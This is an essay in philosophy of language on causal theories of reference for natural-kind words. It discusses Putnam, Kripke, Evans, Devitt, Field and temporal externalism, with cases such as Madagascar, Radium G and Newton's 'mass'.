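*Lewis on magnetism* stresses that Lewis wanted naturalness to explain how our whole theory could be false, not what each word refers to. But a causal theorist could also use it to explain what a word refers to. Contact with a nugget would limit the candidates to kinds the nugget belongs to, and the word would refer to the most natural of these, without any need for a description. *Non-Naturalism and Reference*, a paper about moral and other normative words, argues that causal theories need this help because the qua problem otherwise defeats them.

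The appeal to natural properties plausibly explains how the goldsmith could name gold rather than metal in general. If silver is more natural than metal, gold presumably is too, so the goldsmith could have named gold even without contrasting it with brass. The word "metal" can still refer to metals in general, because people also apply it to iron and tin, and no single element fits that use.

For the isotope the answer depends on how one measures naturalness. Atoms of gold's stable isotope resemble one another more closely than atoms of gold in general, because they also have the same number of neutrons. If closer resemblance makes a kind more natural, "gold" names the isotope. If a shorter definition does, it names the element, since "79 protons" is shorter than "79 protons and 118 neutrons". But "contains protons" is shorter than either. Brevity alone would favour a kind that includes nearly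 everything the goldsmith ever touched, and only his refusal to call wood or brass "gold" would prevent his word from naming it. (Lewis's own example of silver avoids the difficulty, because natural silver is a nearly equal mixture of two stable isotopes.)

Resemblance causes the same trouble with animals. Siamese cats resemble each other more than cats in general do, so a word grounded in one Siamese would again name the breed rather than cats in general. Naturalness also does little to explain why "rabbit" refers to whole rabbits. Lewis himself thought that the attached parts of rabbits, and brief stages in their lives, were only a little less natural than rabbits, if at all.

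Perhaps the natural kinds are the ones that support induction, so that what people learn from some members will probably hold of the rest. Lewis expected natural properties to support induction too, but *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* questions whether the same properties matter for meaning and for induction. Even if they do, the goldsmith could not have used induction to separate the element from the isotope, because all his nuggets belonged to both.

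## How a word is passed on and how its reference shifts

The goldsmith had gold in front of him, but most people who use a natural-kind word have borrowed it, often from someone who had borrowed it too. Soames says he routinely uses "bauxite", "tungsten", "wildebeest" and "pulsar", although he can't describe any of these kinds in a way that singles it out.

Suppose a student first meets "bauxite" in a geography lesson. On the causal theory, borrowing works like this:

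1. The teacher uses the word. Her use already refers to bauxite because of where she got it.
2. The student takes up the word, intending to use it for whatever the teacher used it for.
3. The student later uses the word herself, and it refers to bauxite even if she has forgotten the lesson.
4. Someone else hears it from her and takes it up with the same intention.

The woman who names her aardvark "Napoleon" fails at the second step, because she doesn't intend to go on using the name for the emperor. Kripke's condition applies when a speaker learns a word. Michaelson (2022) notes in *The Vagaries of Reference* that some readers have applied it to every later use as well, but doubts that Kripke meant this. The stronger condition would be hard to meet, since someone who has forgotten who she learned a word from can hardly still intend to use it as that person did.

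A word's sound can change as it is passed on. If a typing error made Michaelson's parents' dog Randy famous as "Candy", strangers who used that name would still refer to Randy.

### The division of linguistic labour

Many people want their wedding rings to be gold, but few of them can test whether a ring is gold. Putnam pointed out that they don't need to, because they can rely on those who can. He called this the division of linguistic labour. Everyone who cares about gold needs the word, but only some need a way of recognizing the metal. Putnam compared such words to steamships, which take a crew to operate, and complained that philosophers had treated all words like hammers, which one person can use alone.

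Hilary Putnam's concepts of an elm and a beech were the same, but his words "elm" and "beech" were true of different trees. The difference came from other speakers, some of whom could tell the trees apart.

He makes the same point with pots and pans. Suppose that only a metallurgist can tell aluminium pans from molybdenum ones, and that people on Twin Earth make their pans of molybdenum and call it "aluminium". An ordinary speaker on Earth and her counterpart on Twin Earth may have exactly the same thoughts about their pans, but their words are true of different metals. Experts on either planet can easily tell the metals apart, unlike the two liquids in 1750.

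Putnam hypothesized that every linguistic community has at least some words of this sort, but he didn't think all words were like this. "Chair" isn't, and "water" became such a word only with the rise of chemistry.

Putnam concluded that the state of the whole community fixes the extension of these words. This does not mean that the experts' *tests* fix it. On his account, "water" was true of H2O in 1750, when there were no experts on water. Experts on trees contribute to the reference of "elm" by regularly applying the word to elms, which gives everyone else a use to borrow. If they all misidentified some unusual tree, people who relied on them would be wrong about it too.

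### How little a borrower needs to know

For Putnam, a speaker has to know the stereotype associated with a word, but the stereotype can contain very little. For "molybdenum", knowing that it is a metal may be enough. Devitt and Sterelny don't require a borrower to know even that much, but Fernández Moreno requires some description.

In 1973, the British philosopher Gareth Evans described a case that suggests a causal link to earlier uses of a name is not enough to preserve its reference. Noonan retells it in *The Problem of Reference Change*. A man in a pub overhears people talking about Louis XIII of France, whom they call "Louis", and joins in. Evans agrees with Kripke that the man refers to the king, although he knows only what he has picked up from the conversation. Long afterwards, the man has forgotten that evening and has somehow come to associate "Louis" with a basketball player.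 His use of the name still goes back causally to the conversation, but Evans denies that the man is in any interesting sense talking about the king.

Something similar could happen with a natural-kind word. If someone heard "elm" once, forgot the occasion and now uses the word for an antelope she imagines she has read about, it would be strange to say that she has false beliefs about trees. But if she asks a friend what an elm is, she is asking about elms, even though she knows nothing about them. This suggests that taking part in other people's use of a word matters more for borrowing it than having any particular piece of knowledge. People who thought whales were fish still took part in this way, since they talked about whales with others who used the word for the same animals.

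### Putting the chain into a description

Causal descriptivists think the borrower does have a description that singles out the right thing. Leading defenders of this view include Frederick Kroon, David Lewis and Frank Jackson. Lewis agreed that Kripke had refuted theories that identify a name's bearer by famous deeds, but thought a better description could mention how the speaker learned the name. Such a description might be "the place I have heard of under that name" for a place, or "the kind my teachers called 'elm'" for "elm".

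Such a description avoids the standard counterexamples. Putnam's descriptions of elms and beeches would differ because his teachers used a different word for each tree. Someone who knows only that Feynman was a physicist can still think of him as the man she has heard others call "Feynman". Lewis refers readers to the causal theorists' writings for the exact causal relation that the description involves. A causal descriptivist can therefore reach any correct verdict that the causal theory reaches.

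Suppose a speaker thinks of elms as whatever kind her word "elm" inherited its reference to. Soames objects that this description can't be what makes the word refer to elms, since it fits them only because the word already refers to them. "The kind my teachers called 'elm'" doesn't have quite this defect, since it mentions the teachers' reference and not the speaker's own. But the teachers may have the same sort of description, as may the people who taught them, and someone further back must have referred to elms in another way. If a chain of speakers connects her with that person, it is unclear what the description adds.

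A descriptivist can answer that Kripke himself required a borrower to intend to use a word for whatever her source used it for. A borrower with that intention is thinking of the referent under the description "what my source used this word for". Noonan observes that, for this reason, neither the first use of a name at a baptism nor a borrower's first use can be a counterexample to the description theory. Counterexamples can arise only later, once the borrower has lost the original intention.

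This answer seems right about the moment of learning, but it doesn't cover the student who has forgotten her geography lesson. A descriptivist has to attribute another description to her, such as "what people around here call 'bauxite'".

Ordinary speakers probably do not have such descriptions in mind. A small child can use "dog" without having any thoughts about words and their sources. Jackson replies that the description may be implicit. Kripke refuted particular descriptions by telling stories and asking whom a name would refer to in them. Jackson thinks that since we can answer these questions, we must be following some pattern. In principle, one could collect our answers for all possible situations into a single long description, even if none of us could state it.

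Soames has three replies:

- To refute a proposed description, we need a clear answer about only one story. It doesn't follow that we have an answer for every story, and when a speaker's intentions conflict we may not.
- The long description must not use other names and kind words whose reference depends on the word it is supposed to explain. Nobody has shown how to write one that avoids this for all such words at once.
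- How a word came to have its reference is a fact about its history. Speakers need to know what the word refers to, but they don't need to know that history.

Even if our judgements about philosophers' stories track what a word refers to, they might not determine it. Given enough detail about a family, most people can say who is whose grandmother, but their ability to do so doesn't make anyone a grandmother. Jackson could say that reference is different because it depends on how speakers are disposed to use their words. That is plausible for some dispositions, but he would need to argue that the disposition to judge philosophers' stories is one of them.

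### The trouble with "Madagascar"

Evans turned Kripke's picture into a definite rule, which Noonan quotes. In simpler words:

*A speaker's use of "N" refers to x if a chain leads from that use back to an event in which x acquired the name "N", and everyone who received the name along the chain intended to use it for what their source used it for.*

If this rule is correct, a name can't change its reference by accident, because each speaker refers to whatever the previous speaker referred to. Only someone who intends to start a new use, like the aardvark's owner, can change what the name refers to.

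A name's reference can shift by accident. In one of Evans's examples, two mothers name their babies and someone then mistakenly swaps the babies. The man everybody has since known as Jack is not the baby whose mother gave him that name. Every use of the name leads back to the other baby, yet "Jack" is plainly the name of the man who answers to it.

His best-known example is "Madagascar", which he took from a book on place names published in 1898. According to that book, an earlier form of the word was the name of part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood a report from Malay or Arab sailors, and as a result the name passed to the island. Polo thought he was following local usage, and his readers followed him. By the rule, people who say "Madagascar" today should still be talking about part of the mainland, but they are talking about the island.

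The philosopher John Burgess traced the history of the name "Madagascar" in *Madagascar revisited* (2014) and concluded that the decisive change came in the sixteenth century, not the seventeenth. Polo never saw the island, and several large islands lie off the African coast, so he can hardly have had this one in mind. Michaelson, who draws on Burgess, reports that the Portuguese captain Diogo Dias came upon the island around 1500, after a wind blew him off course. His crew called it Saint Lawrence. Their maps probably showed a large island labelled "Madagascar", which mapmakers had drawn because of Polo's book, but people applied that name to the actual island only later.

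These corrections change who was responsible, but the rule still fails, because whoever matched the island to the map presumably meant to use the name as the mapmakers did.

Michael Dummett argued at the time that Kripke had no good way to allow for such changes. If the chain requires only that speakers intend to keep the same reference, they can fail, and the reference can change. If it requires that they succeed, the account is true but almost uninformative, since it means only that a name keeps its reference as long as everyone keeps its reference.

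Kripke replied that a speaker can have two conflicting intentions. Suppose you see Jones raking leaves, mistake him for Smith and say "Smith is raking leaves". You intend in general to use "Smith" for Smith, but on this occasion you also intend to talk about the man in front of you. If people in a community made the same mistake habitually, the second intention could come to matter more for communication and override the first. Tracing the chain back past that shift would then give the wrong referent.

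Kripke admitted that this was vague. That matters little if he is offering only a picture, but anyone who wants a theory still has to say when one intention overrides the other.

### Evans's dominant source

Evans thought that whatever gives a word its meaning has to continue to operate for the word to keep that meaning. He therefore moved the relevant causal connection so that it runs from a thing to the information speakers associate with a name. On his account, the name refers to the *dominant* source of that information.

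In Gareth Evans's main example, a young man nicknamed Turnip leaves his village to seek his fortune. Many years later a stranger settles there as a hermit, and a few old villagers wrongly conclude that Turnip has come back. Everyone starts calling the hermit "Turnip". If the old villagers learned the truth, they would say that the hermit isn't Turnip. But once they have died, the hermit may be the source of nearly everything the others associate with the name, in which case it refers to him. If stories about the young man still mattered greatly to the village, however, he might remain the dominant source.

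This explains why "Madagascar" now refers to the island, since what people now associate with the name comes overwhelmingly from there. It also works for "elm" and "beech", since Putnam's ideas of the two trees could have had different sources even though the ideas were the same.

The weak point in Evans's account is the term "dominant". A source can be dominant without supplying the most information, because a single important fact may outweigh many trivial ones. Evans illustrates this with an impostor who takes Napoleon's place. If the switch happened while Napoleon was an unknown officer, we would say Napoleon was the impostor who later became emperor. If it happened late in his career, we would say someone else impersonated Napoleon at Waterloo. Evans says the difference seems to lie entirely in how we would react on learning the facts.

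Noonan argues that this makes Evans's theory hard to distinguish from causal descriptivism. A descriptivist can also give some descriptions more weight than others, and use speakers' reactions to decide which carry the most. If speakers would say that the hermit is Turnip, then the hermit is both the dominant source and the man who fits their weightiest descriptions. Evans could avoid this result by measuring dominance in some other way, but he would have to specify that measure.

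Noonan also asks why "Gödel" hasn't shifted to Schmidt in Kripke's story, if "Madagascar" could shift to the island. The only thing many speakers believe about Gödel is true of Schmidt. Burgess answers that people who used "Madagascar" were acquainted with the island, directly or through others, and had beliefs about *it*. Nobody who has merely heard that Gödel proved a theorem has beliefs about Schmidt in that way.

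Noonan objects that acquaintance isn't essential, since people can introduce a name by description and might do so by accident. He thinks "Gödel" still refers to Gödel because its users see themselves as members of a community and intend to follow its usage. On his view, this means they do have a suitable description, such as "the man under whose name the theorem appeared". That inference is questionable, because someone can take part in a practice without describing it to herself.

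### Settlers and a new bird

Devitt kept the idea that groundings fix reference but denied that the first one fixes it permanently. He explains in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy that people typically ground a name repeatedly by using it in the presence of its bearer. The first naming can't change, but later groundings can connect the name with something else and eventually outweigh the first.

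The same account applies to kind words. English settlers in North America gave the name "robin" to a thrush with a reddish breast, which is much larger than the English robin. If they knew it was a different bird and named it for the resemblance, they were starting a new use on purpose. But suppose that a colony of one hundred people took it for the bird they had known at home. Each had called an English robin "robin" on 200 occasions while looking at one, which makes 20,000 groundings. In the colony, they ground the word in the new bird 5,000 times a year between them. The figures are invented, as are the two ways of weighting them:

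| Years in the colony | Groundings in the English bird | Groundings in the new bird | New bird's share, with equal weights | New bird's share, with old groundings at one-tenth weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 20% | 71% |
| 4 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 50% | 91% |
| 16 | 20,000 | 80,000 | 80% | 98% |

If the word's reference shifts when the new bird's share of the groundings reaches 80 per cent, the shift takes sixteen years when all groundings count equally, but less than two when old groundings count a tenth as much as new ones. Michaelson complains that Devitt's account needs a voting scheme of this kind, much like the weighted descriptions in Searle's cluster theory that the causal theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

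Devitt can fairly reply that the change is gradual and that there need be no exact moment when it happens, just as no exact number of hairs separates the bald from everyone else. This deals with the choice between 79 and 80 per cent, but not with the weights, which make a large difference because they determine whether the settlers are still talking about English robins after two years.

It also matters whose groundings are counted. People in England went on calling the old bird "robin", and if the table included their groundings, the new bird's would never match the old bird's in number. Presumably the count should cover only people who regularly talk to one another. The colony's word can then shift while the word in England stays as it was, leaving two words with the same sound. "Madagascar" did not split in this way, because the older use died out.

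In the fourth year, neither species accounts for most of the samples. Unlike a name such as "Madagascar", a kind word could then refer to a broader kind that includes both. But this broader kind is a poor candidate, because the smallest zoological group containing both birds also contains blackbirds and nightingales, which the settlers had seen in England and never called robins. Devitt allows for a period in which the reference is indeterminate, and others would say that the word partially denotes each species.

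### When the new use begins

Suppose a settler in America looks into a nest in her first spring and says "Robins lay blue eggs". This is true of the American bird but not of the English one. If all groundings of the word count equally, Devitt's account implies that she has said something false about English robins. It also implies that her neighbours will keep making such mistakes for years, although they understand each other and can all see the eggs.

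Michaelson's alternative, which he develops for names, would let the new use begin at once. On this view, a speaker can baptize something without intending to. Her utterance is a baptism and not just a mistake because it turns out to be the first significant step towards an established practice. Michaelson compares this to Louis Armstrong's improvised singing on "Heebie Jeebies", which he says counts as the first scat singing only because of what other musicians went on to do.

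The old use needn't end when the new one begins. Michaelson imagines a hermit on Madagascar who is moved overnight, without noticing, to an identical island on Twin Earth. Most philosophers think his word "Madagascar" would keep referring to the old island for quite some time. To allow for this, Michaelson prefers to say a confused speaker takes part in two practices at once. On this view, the settler's remark about the eggs is true relative to the new practice and false relative to the old, and there may be no answer to what "robin" refers to unless we choose one of the practices.

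This describes the early years better than a running count does, and it identifies when the new use starts without needing weights. Michaelson concedes that it doesn't identify when the old use ends. It also makes what the settler said depend on events that may happen after her death. If the colony had failed in its first winter and the survivors had gone home, her words would have been only a mistake about English birds.

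Michaelson accepts this consequence and argues that many events have features that depend on later events. But later musicians affected only how we classify Armstrong's recording, not which notes he sang. What a speaker says seems more like the notes, since her listeners have to respond to it when she speaks.

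## Discoveries that earlier use of a word did not settle

The settlers who called an American thrush a "robin" may not have noticed that it was a new bird. In other cases, people know they have found something new but can't tell whether an old word applies to it, because no earlier use of the word settles the question. The causal theory seems to rule this out. If samples tied "gold" to an underlying nature, a newly found substance either has that nature or lacks it, so the word was already true or false of it before anyone found it.

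### Open texture

Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that most of our empirical concepts "are not delimited in all possible directions". Suppose a creature looks, feels and purrs like a cat, but later grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. You could call it a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species, and Waismann thought that our use of "cat" gives us no reason to prefer either answer.

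He called this feature of words open texture. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, say that a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the established use of the word nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether the word applies. So we might know all about the giant cat and still have to decide what to call it.

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Heap" and "pink" are vague because people waver over borderline cases. We know which cases cause the trouble and can reduce it by adopting a rule. For example, we could agree to call a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. Such a rule can't remove open texture, because we can't foresee everything that might turn up. A word can have open texture even if people never waver over the cases they actually meet.

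Earlier use of the word "mother" did not settle whether a child's mother is the woman who supplied the egg or the woman who gave birth. Until doctors learned to transfer embryos, these were always the same woman, so nobody had any reason to choose. When they are different women, we could call either of them the mother, or both, or neither. The philosopher Simon Blackburn thinks it is fruitless to ask which is the real mother. A court may have good reasons for choosing one answer, but those reasons will concern children and parents, not what the word already meant. People can also avoid the choice by coining new terms, such as "gestational mother".

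Schloeder points out that if people had grounded "mother" in samples, as the causal theory says they grounded "gold", every woman in the sample would have both produced the egg and given birth. When one woman produces the egg and another gives birth, neither is the mother if the word requires both, and both are if either is enough. Either way, earlier use would have settled who the mother is. But "mother" may not be a word that people ground in samples, so a critic of the causal theory needs a better example.

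Waismann offered gold. He imagined a substance that looked like gold and passed every chemical test for it but gave off a new sort of radiation. Causal theorists have a ready answer, which is that chemists might not *know* whether this substance was gold although there was a fact about it all along. But Waismann's chemists needn't be ignorant of anything. They have found a difference that their theory of gold never mentioned, without finding a mistake in the theory, and they have to decide whether a difference of that sort matters. (Reactors now produce radioactive gold, and chemists call it gold, but they had settled how to talk about such cases before anyone made it.)

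### Birds, houses and an aeroplane

In "Predicate Meets Property" (1982), the philosopher Mark Wilson described islanders whose word could have developed in either of two ways. In Iikawa and Sasaki's retelling, the islanders, whom Wilson calls druids, drifted to a desert island in ancient times and speak a language similar to Old English. When an aeroplane first flies over, they call it a "bird". If they had first found the same aeroplane after it had crashed, they would have called it a "house".

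Wilson concludes that before the islanders encountered the aeroplane, their word "bird" was true of birds and false of other things only within the range of objects they were used to, much as a thermometer works properly only under certain conditions. Outside that range, it was indeterminate whether "bird" applied.

A causal theorist will say that the islanders' samples were all animals with a common ancestry, so the aeroplane was never in the extension of "bird", and islanders who called it a bird were either making a mistake or starting a new use. The story can't easily refute this, because Wilson stipulates that the islanders go on calling the aeroplane a bird. Kripke would expect speakers of a natural-kind word to stop applying it to the aeroplane once they had looked inside. If these islanders don't, perhaps their word meant something like "flying thing". An episode in which scientists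 had to extend a real natural-kind word would be better evidence.

### Whether Radium G was lead

Schloeder gives the discovery of isotopes as an example. At the start of the twentieth century, chemists regarded an element as a substance they couldn't separate any further, and assumed each place in the periodic table held just one. In 1913, the British chemist Frederick Soddy reported that more than forty products of radioactive decay shared ten of these places. No chemical process could separate the substances in the same place, but they differed in atomic weight.

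Radium G was the substance left when radium had finished decaying. A radium atom has a weight of about 226 and loses five helium nuclei, each with a weight of 4, as it decays, so Radium G should have had a weight of 206. Chemists could not separate it from lead, but the international table gave the weight of lead as 207.1.

Soddy predicted that the end products of several decay series would be lead. He also reported that his colleague Alexander Russell had told him a year earlier that Radium G might be a different element that nobody could separate from lead. Chemists could also have stopped using "lead" as the name of an element, on the grounds that what they had been calling lead was a mixture.

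Chemists now say that Radium G is an isotope of lead, lead-206. But for about a decade they spoke interchangeably of several isotopes of one element and of several "isotopic" elements. Soddy did both in 1913. Schloeder finds no trace of a debate about which was correct, and reads Soddy's remark about Russell as crediting Russell with anticipating the discovery, not as criticizing him. Chemists apparently settled on "isotopes of lead" because they found it convenient to have one element in each place in the periodic table. Schloeder concludes that the earlier meaning of "lead" had left open whether Radium G was lead.

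One could object that Soddy and Russell differed only over the technical word "element". If so, chemists may have redefined their own word "lead" while the everyday word kept the reference its samples had given it. Schloeder answers that this would give up one of the causal theory's main attractions, that scientists can discover the nature of the stuff everybody already calls lead.

### Discovering and deciding

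Schloeder turns the episode into an argument against the causal theory. With the steps slightly rearranged, it runs as follows:

1. "Lead" refers to everything that has a particular underlying nature, which the samples fixed.
2. If so, it is a fact that Radium G is lead, or a fact that it isn't.
3. If there is such a fact, science ought to discover it and not decide it.
4. The chemists who followed Soddy proceeded as science ought to.
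5. Therefore they discovered, and did not decide, that Radium G is lead.

The conclusion follows from the four premises, but Schloeder thinks the history shows it is false. He therefore rejects premise 1, the causal theory's account of "lead".

Premise 2 seems safe if the underlying nature is an atomic number, since an atom either has 82 protons or doesn't. Causal theorists can also explain why the samples supported applying "lead" to the element rather than to a single isotope. Unlike gold, which has only one stable isotope, ordinary lead is a mixture of four, and about a quarter of it is lead-206. The samples therefore already contained the isotope that Soddy knew as Radium G, and the property all their atoms shared was having 82 protons.

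This reply is good but not decisive. Every lump of ordinary lead also contained a blend of isotopes with an average atomic weight of about 207, which pure Radium G lacks. If chemists had classified substances by the average atomic weight of a sample, they could have said that "lead" named the blend. The samples support the view that "lead" named the element only if the word's reference depended on the nature of their atoms, and the causal theorist still has to explain what made it depend on that.

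Premise 3 is the weakest. Schloeder argues that if "Radium G is lead" was already true, chemists who adopted Russell's way of speaking would have made it false, and that changing the facts for convenience is bad science. But a new definition changes which sentences are true without changing what Radium G is like. When astronomers redefined "planet" in 2006 and so excluded Pluto, they didn't alter or suppress any fact about Pluto. Schloeder agrees in principle that scientists may define their terms as they like, but replies that if science need not respect the truth of "Radium G is lead", we learn nothing useful about science from the causal theory. That goes too far, since we could still use the theory to work out whether people who used the word before 1913 had said something true.

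The chemists' silence is some evidence that earlier use did not favour Soddy's way of speaking. If it had, adopting Russell's would have changed the word's meaning, and one might expect somebody to have warned readers.

Nobody accuses the chemists of bad science, so premise 4 is hard to deny. But the way of speaking they chose for convenience could also, without their knowing it, have been the one that fitted the earlier use of "lead". Schloeder objects that it is hard to say what evidence could have shown them whether Radium G was *really* lead. A causal theorist can suggest the composition of ordinary lead, which physicists did not measure until the 1920s. If that suggestion is right, the chemists decided how to speak before anyone could discover whether they were right, and premises 3 and 4 can't both be true.

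The argument shows that causal theorists must either explain why atoms mattered more than lumps or accept that the samples left the answer open, but it doesn't refute the causal theory.

### Guinea pigs

In 2003, Joseph LaPorte described similar decisions in biology. Some biologists had claimed in 1996 that guinea pigs are not rodents. Their evidence suggested that any common ancestor of guinea pigs and mice was also an ancestor of primates. Biologists who wanted "rodent" to name an ancestor and all its descendants could then exclude guinea pigs, include primates, or stop using the word for such a group. LaPorte thinks that, given the earlier use of "rodent", calling guinea pigs rodents was neither quite right nor quite wrong.

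(Biologists have since gone back to classifying guinea pigs as rodents. This doesn't affect LaPorte's point, which is about what the earlier use of the word would have settled if the evidence had held up.)

The biologist Michael Ghiselin had already concluded in 1987 that scientists redefine their terms as knowledge advances, and that philosophers should therefore dismiss the causal theory. LaPorte replies that Ghiselin had confused two claims:

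- If people successfully ground a natural-kind word, it refers to whatever has the underlying nature fixed by that grounding.
- Scientists find out what a word refers to without changing what it refers to.

LaPorte rejects the claim about scientists but keeps the claim about grounding. On his view, biologists can change what "rodent" refers to even after people have grounded it successfully.

Many philosophers had welcomed the causal theory as an answer to the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, and giving up the claim about scientists weakens that answer. According to Kuukkanen (2010), in *Kuhn on Essentialism and the Causal Theory of Reference*, Kuhn thought the theory a breakthrough for proper names but rejected it for scientific kind words. He held that learned patterns of similarity and difference determine what such words apply to, and that a scientific revolution can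 rearrange these patterns. If so, it is hard to say that chemists before and after a revolution disagree about the same substances, or that the later ones know more about them. Causal theorists wanted to say that both groups refer to whatever substances the original samples were samples of.

But the decision about lead was too minor to cause much damage of this kind. Soddy and Russell described the same experiments, and each could easily translate the other's way of speaking into his own.

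LaPorte explains the biologists' freedom by saying that the earlier use of "rodent" was vague, and that they made the word more precise when they found a borderline case. In effect, he rejects premise 2, because a word can have a reference that leaves some cases unsettled.

Schloeder replies that these are not borderline cases. If guinea pigs were borderline rodents, they ought to lie between clear rodents and clear non-rodents. But on the 1996 evidence, a group that included both mice and guinea pigs would also have to include primates, which are clear non-rodents. And even if Soddy had owned a machine that could confirm that every atom in a sample was chemically the same as lead, he would still have faced the same question about Radium G.

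Schloeder is right that this isn't the kind of vagueness found in "heap". But LaPorte can drop the term "vagueness" and still say that the grounding left some cases undecided. He would then need another account of what the natural-kind word referred to before speakers decided those cases.

### Partial denotation

In 1973 the American philosopher Hartry Field suggested that a word can partially denote more than one thing. On his account, a sentence containing such a word is true if it is true on every interpretation that assigns the word one of those things, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither.

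Field's example was Isaac Newton's word "mass". Einstein's theory of relativity distinguishes two quantities that Newton could not have told apart. A body's rest mass, also called its proper mass, is the same however fast the body moves. Its relativistic mass, *m*, increases with its speed, *v*:

*m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²)*

Here *m₀* is the rest mass and *c* is the speed of light. At the Earth's orbital speed, the relativistic mass and the rest mass differ by about five parts in a billion, so nothing Newton measured could have determined which of them his word "mass" referred to. At 0.6 of the speed of light, the square root is √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8, and the relativistic mass is 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times the rest mass.

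Take a body with a rest mass of 1 kilogram moving at that speed. According to relativity, its momentum is 0.75, in units of a kilogram times the speed of light. Four things that a Newtonian might say then fare as follows:

| Sentence | If "mass" is rest mass | If "mass" is relativistic mass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) A body's momentum is its mass times its velocity | False: 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 | True: 1.25 × 0.6 = 0.75 | Neither true nor false |
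| (b) A body's mass doesn't depend on its speed | True | False | Neither true nor false |
| (c) Of two bodies moving at the same speed, the one with more mass has more momentum | True | True | True |
| (a) and (b) together | False | False | False |

Field's proposal lets us say that Newton was talking about something and that much of what he said was true, although no single quantity behaves in all the ways he thought mass did. It also fits the causal theory well, because Newton's use of the word "mass" was causally connected with both quantities.

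We can treat "lead" in the same way. Suppose that before 1913 it partially denoted everything with 82 protons and partially denoted the ordinary blend of isotopes. At that time, "Lead is denser than iron" was true, and "Radium G is lead" was neither true nor false. Chemists made the second sentence true by choosing to use "lead" for everything with 82 protons.

Schloeder objects that on this view earlier use still settles too much. If "Radium G is lead" was neither true nor false, he argues, that is a fact about earlier use that science ought to respond to, and he thinks it would favour abandoning "lead" as the name of an element. He wants all the chemists' options to have been equally open. But it isn't clear why an undecided case should count against keeping a word, when people can just decide it. And if earlier use favoured none of the options, as Schloeder himself holds, that is also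 a fact about earlier use, so his objection seems to count against his own view as much as Field's.

Iikawa and Sasaki object that partial denotation gives up the lesson of Twin Earth. They argue that because people in the sixteenth century could not distinguish water from XYZ, their word "water" would have partially denoted both. If one of them had called a glass of XYZ "water", the remark would have been neither true nor false, whereas externalists want to say that it was false. This would be a serious objection if partial denotation depended on what speakers can distinguish, but it can depend instead on what causes them to use the word, as it does for "mass". On that account, "water" would not have partially denoted XYZ, because XYZ was never among the causes of anyone's use of the word on Earth.

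### Letting the future count

Temporal externalism is the view that later use of a word can help to determine what earlier speakers meant by it. Most physicists today use "mass" only for rest mass, so if temporal externalism is right, perhaps Newton was referring to rest mass all along.

Its best-known defender, Henry Jackman, adapted Wilson's story. According to *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?*, a critique of the view, he imagines an islander called Edwin who uses the word "ave" for birds and believes that all aves are alive and that only aves can fly. If Edwin first sees the aeroplane in flight, he calls it an ave, takes himself to have always meant *flying thing*, and gives up the belief that all aves are alive. If he first finds it crashed, he takes himself to have always meant *bird*, and gives up the belief that only aves can fly.

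Edwin's life before he met the aeroplane is the same in both versions, so his earlier use and beliefs can't explain why what he meant differs between them. Temporal externalists say he is right about himself in both, because what he meant depended partly on what happened next. Jackman (1999), in *We Live Forwards But Understand Backwards*, bases this on the idea that speakers see themselves as taking part in a shared practice that extends over time. "Accidental" later developments in that practice can therefore affect what they mean now.

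Jackman (2020), in *Construction and continuity*, says that later use matters only where past and present use fails to determine a word's exact extension, so future speakers can't make our words refer to anything they like. He mentions open texture as a reason to think that past and present use leaves the exact extension of every word undetermined.

In *Temporal Externalism, Normativity and Use*, Jackman also argues from the way we report what people said in the past. He observes that our reports treat their words as more determinate than their use up to that time could have made them. If the reports are true, either later use helps determine meaning or use doesn't determine meaning at all, and he prefers the first conclusion. But such reports may be only approximately true. A historian who writes that Newton held a certain belief about mass may be using the nearest modern word without implying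 that it means exactly what Newton's did.

Iikawa and Sasaki combine temporal externalism with descriptions, which they hope will solve the qua problem. They illustrate the combination with Antoine Lavoisier, the eighteenth-century French chemist, who believed that oxygen was the source of all acids. That was false, but he still seems to have been talking about oxygen. Their explanation has three parts:

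1. Lavoisier and modern chemists share some descriptions of oxygen, such as that a certain experiment produces it.
2. Modern chemistry has a further description, of oxygen's composition, that explains why the shared descriptions are true.
3. Modern chemists regard Lavoisier's word as having the same reference as theirs, so it refers to whatever fits their explanatory description.

Lavoisier therefore didn't need an accurate description of his own. Under the theory, people in the past can have been as ignorant as Kripke and Putnam said they were, provided that someone later gives a more accurate description.

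Iikawa and Sasaki also repeat temporal externalists' platinum example. In the eighteenth century, people identified gold as the metal that dissolves only in aqua regia, a mixture of acids, but platinum passes the same test. Temporal externalists say that if people had decided to call platinum "gold", the word would have been true of platinum even in earlier centuries. This example is less persuasive than the case of lead, because people's contact with gold had already excluded platinum from the reference of "gold", so the decision would look more like a change of reference.

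Critics find it hard to believe that what someone says can depend on the future. Jackman (2005), in *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice*, replies that they confuse our general beliefs about meaning with our practice of reporting what people said, which he thinks supports him. *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* raises a different problem. If Edwin has understood "ave" the same way all along, he must have had a stable belief about it that already covered aeroplanes, which is absurd. Jussi Haukioja's defence of the view in *Semantic Burden-Shifting and Temporal Externalism* (2019) suggests how to avoid this. Edwin needs only a disposition to revise his use of the word in light of his community's later use. He can have this disposition without any belief about aeroplanes, just as people in 1750 could be ready to learn from chemists without any belief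 about hydrogen.

The most serious objection is that temporal externalism leaves too little room for later speakers to be wrong. Jackman reports that Sarah Sawyer raises a version of this objection, and Reinikainen argued in 2022 that thinking an earlier word had a certain meaning must differ from being right about it. Iikawa and Sasaki answer that modern chemists can go wrong in two ways. First, the description they rely on may fit nothing or fail to single out one kind. Second, they may be wrong about which descriptions they share with Lavoisier. For example, his experiment may never have isolated oxygen.

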